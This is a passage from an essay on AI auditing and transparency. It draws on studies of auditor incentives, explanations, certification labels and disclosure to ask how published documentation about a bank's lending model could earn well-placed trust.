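One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, and an aircraft without a safety case might have been no safer. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger rather than assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and written with help from the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted an airworthiness regulator independent of the people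 responsible for budgets and deadlines, and the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should go further and try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove that it is safe will mostly find evidence that it is.

A risk case for the bank's loan-eligibility system might fit on four pages. It would begin with the bank's past refusals of women, which are the most serious reason to doubt the fairness claim, and put the 59 sign-offs near the end.

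### Giving auditors a reason to look

A shorter document will not help if the auditor gains nothing by reading it. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. The auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit, and independent measurements showed that many of the true figures were above it.

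The researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

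The same kind of paperwork became much more truthful when the auditors' incentives changed. In the experiment, an engineer could check a reading by putting a second probe in the chimney. AI auditing often lacks such a check, since nobody can re-measure "responsible governance" this way. The experiment therefore supports repeated tests of error rates and approval gaps more strongly than repeated reviews of policies.

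Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of leading AI developers could become a "checkbox exercise", and some of their remedies resemble Gujarat's. They want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and they urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and they want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. The last idea would help the bank. An audit opinion on the payslip reader could expire as soon as the supplier releases a new version, so that nobody could later show it to a customer as if it were current.

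### How explanations affect trust

Even accurate and thorough disclosure can mislead if readers respond to it badly. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who graded one another's work. Software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or lenient graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third got the explanation along with their original peer grades and how the software had changed them.

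The extra information didn't affect trust among students who got about the grade they expected. Students who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system less if they saw only the grade, but the explanation restored their trust. Showing them the original grades as well removed this benefit.

Kizilcec did not vary how well the software graded, so the results do not show which group's trust was best placed, or that firms should disclose only a moderate amount. A disappointed student who saw that two classmates had given the same essay 60 and 90 might have lost trust for a good reason. If so, the short explanation had reassured people by leaving out the most useful evidence, and the fuller version could be better by O'Neill's standard of well-placed trust.

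People may also respond to the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested an app that recommended meals. Some participants received real explanations, some received none, and some received sentences that looked like explanations but contained no information. The empty sentences produced levels of trust similar to those of the real ones. The study had only 30 participants, so the result is only suggestive, but it raises the concern that a page headed "How we build responsible AI" could gain readers' trust without informing them.

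### Labels, and who applies for them

Certification labels are meant to spare the public from reading long documents. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that auditors had checked an AI system. The label made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased worries about privacy more than worries about whether the system worked well. The survey used imaginary systems, so it could not test whether the label led people to trust the systems that deserved it.

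*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites that had a TRUSTe privacy seal with sites that did not, using independent data on which ones sent spam or spread harmful software. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that people would otherwise have avoided. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company settled.

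Holders of a rival seal with stricter requirements did slightly better than those with no seal, which suggests that the problem is lax checking more than labels themselves. A label for AI systems would therefore need tests that poor systems fail, and its issuer should publish how many applicants it has rejected. The public would also learn more from a grade than from a badge, because a firm with a C can't present itself as equal to a firm with an A.

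### What people ask for

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who disclosed that they had used AI in their work, such as a teacher who used it for grading. Others trusted them less than they trusted people who said nothing. People whose AI use was revealed by someone else lost even more trust, so disclosure may still be the safer choice for anyone likely to be caught. But a firm that doubts anyone will find out has a reason to stay silent. The experiments did not test whether the work was worse, so the loss of trust may have been undeserved.

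People who are asked what would help seldom request a description of the algorithm. In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups about an AI tool that answers questions on pregnancy and the months after birth. The 24 participants were pregnant women and new parents, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas, who support people through childbirth. They disagreed about what makes health information credible, but agreed that they wanted transparency and a way to get problems put right. The researchers concluded that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". They also found that existing tools seldom make clear who decides which information counts as vetted, or who is accountable when an answer does harm.

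These are requests for process information, mostly from the governance row of the matrix. A name and a complaints procedure are also harder to fake than a statement of values, because a user can write to the person and see what happens. Still, people in a focus group are describing what they think would earn their trust. They might trust a tool with a named medical reviewer even if the reviewer had only glanced at it, and the study did not test this.

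Few experiments on process information have compared a good system with a bad one. Research on explanations of individual outputs has done so more often, and the results are not encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people worked with an AI system on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct.

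The bank could run a test of this kind before it publishes a summary of its scoring model. It would write a second summary, equally honest and in the same style, of one of the two models it rejected, and show each version to a few hundred people. If readers rate their trust at seven out of ten for both, the summary doesn't help them tell a good model from a bad one. If they give the chosen model seven and the rejected one four, the summary does help, even if the average reader now trusts the bank's models less than before.
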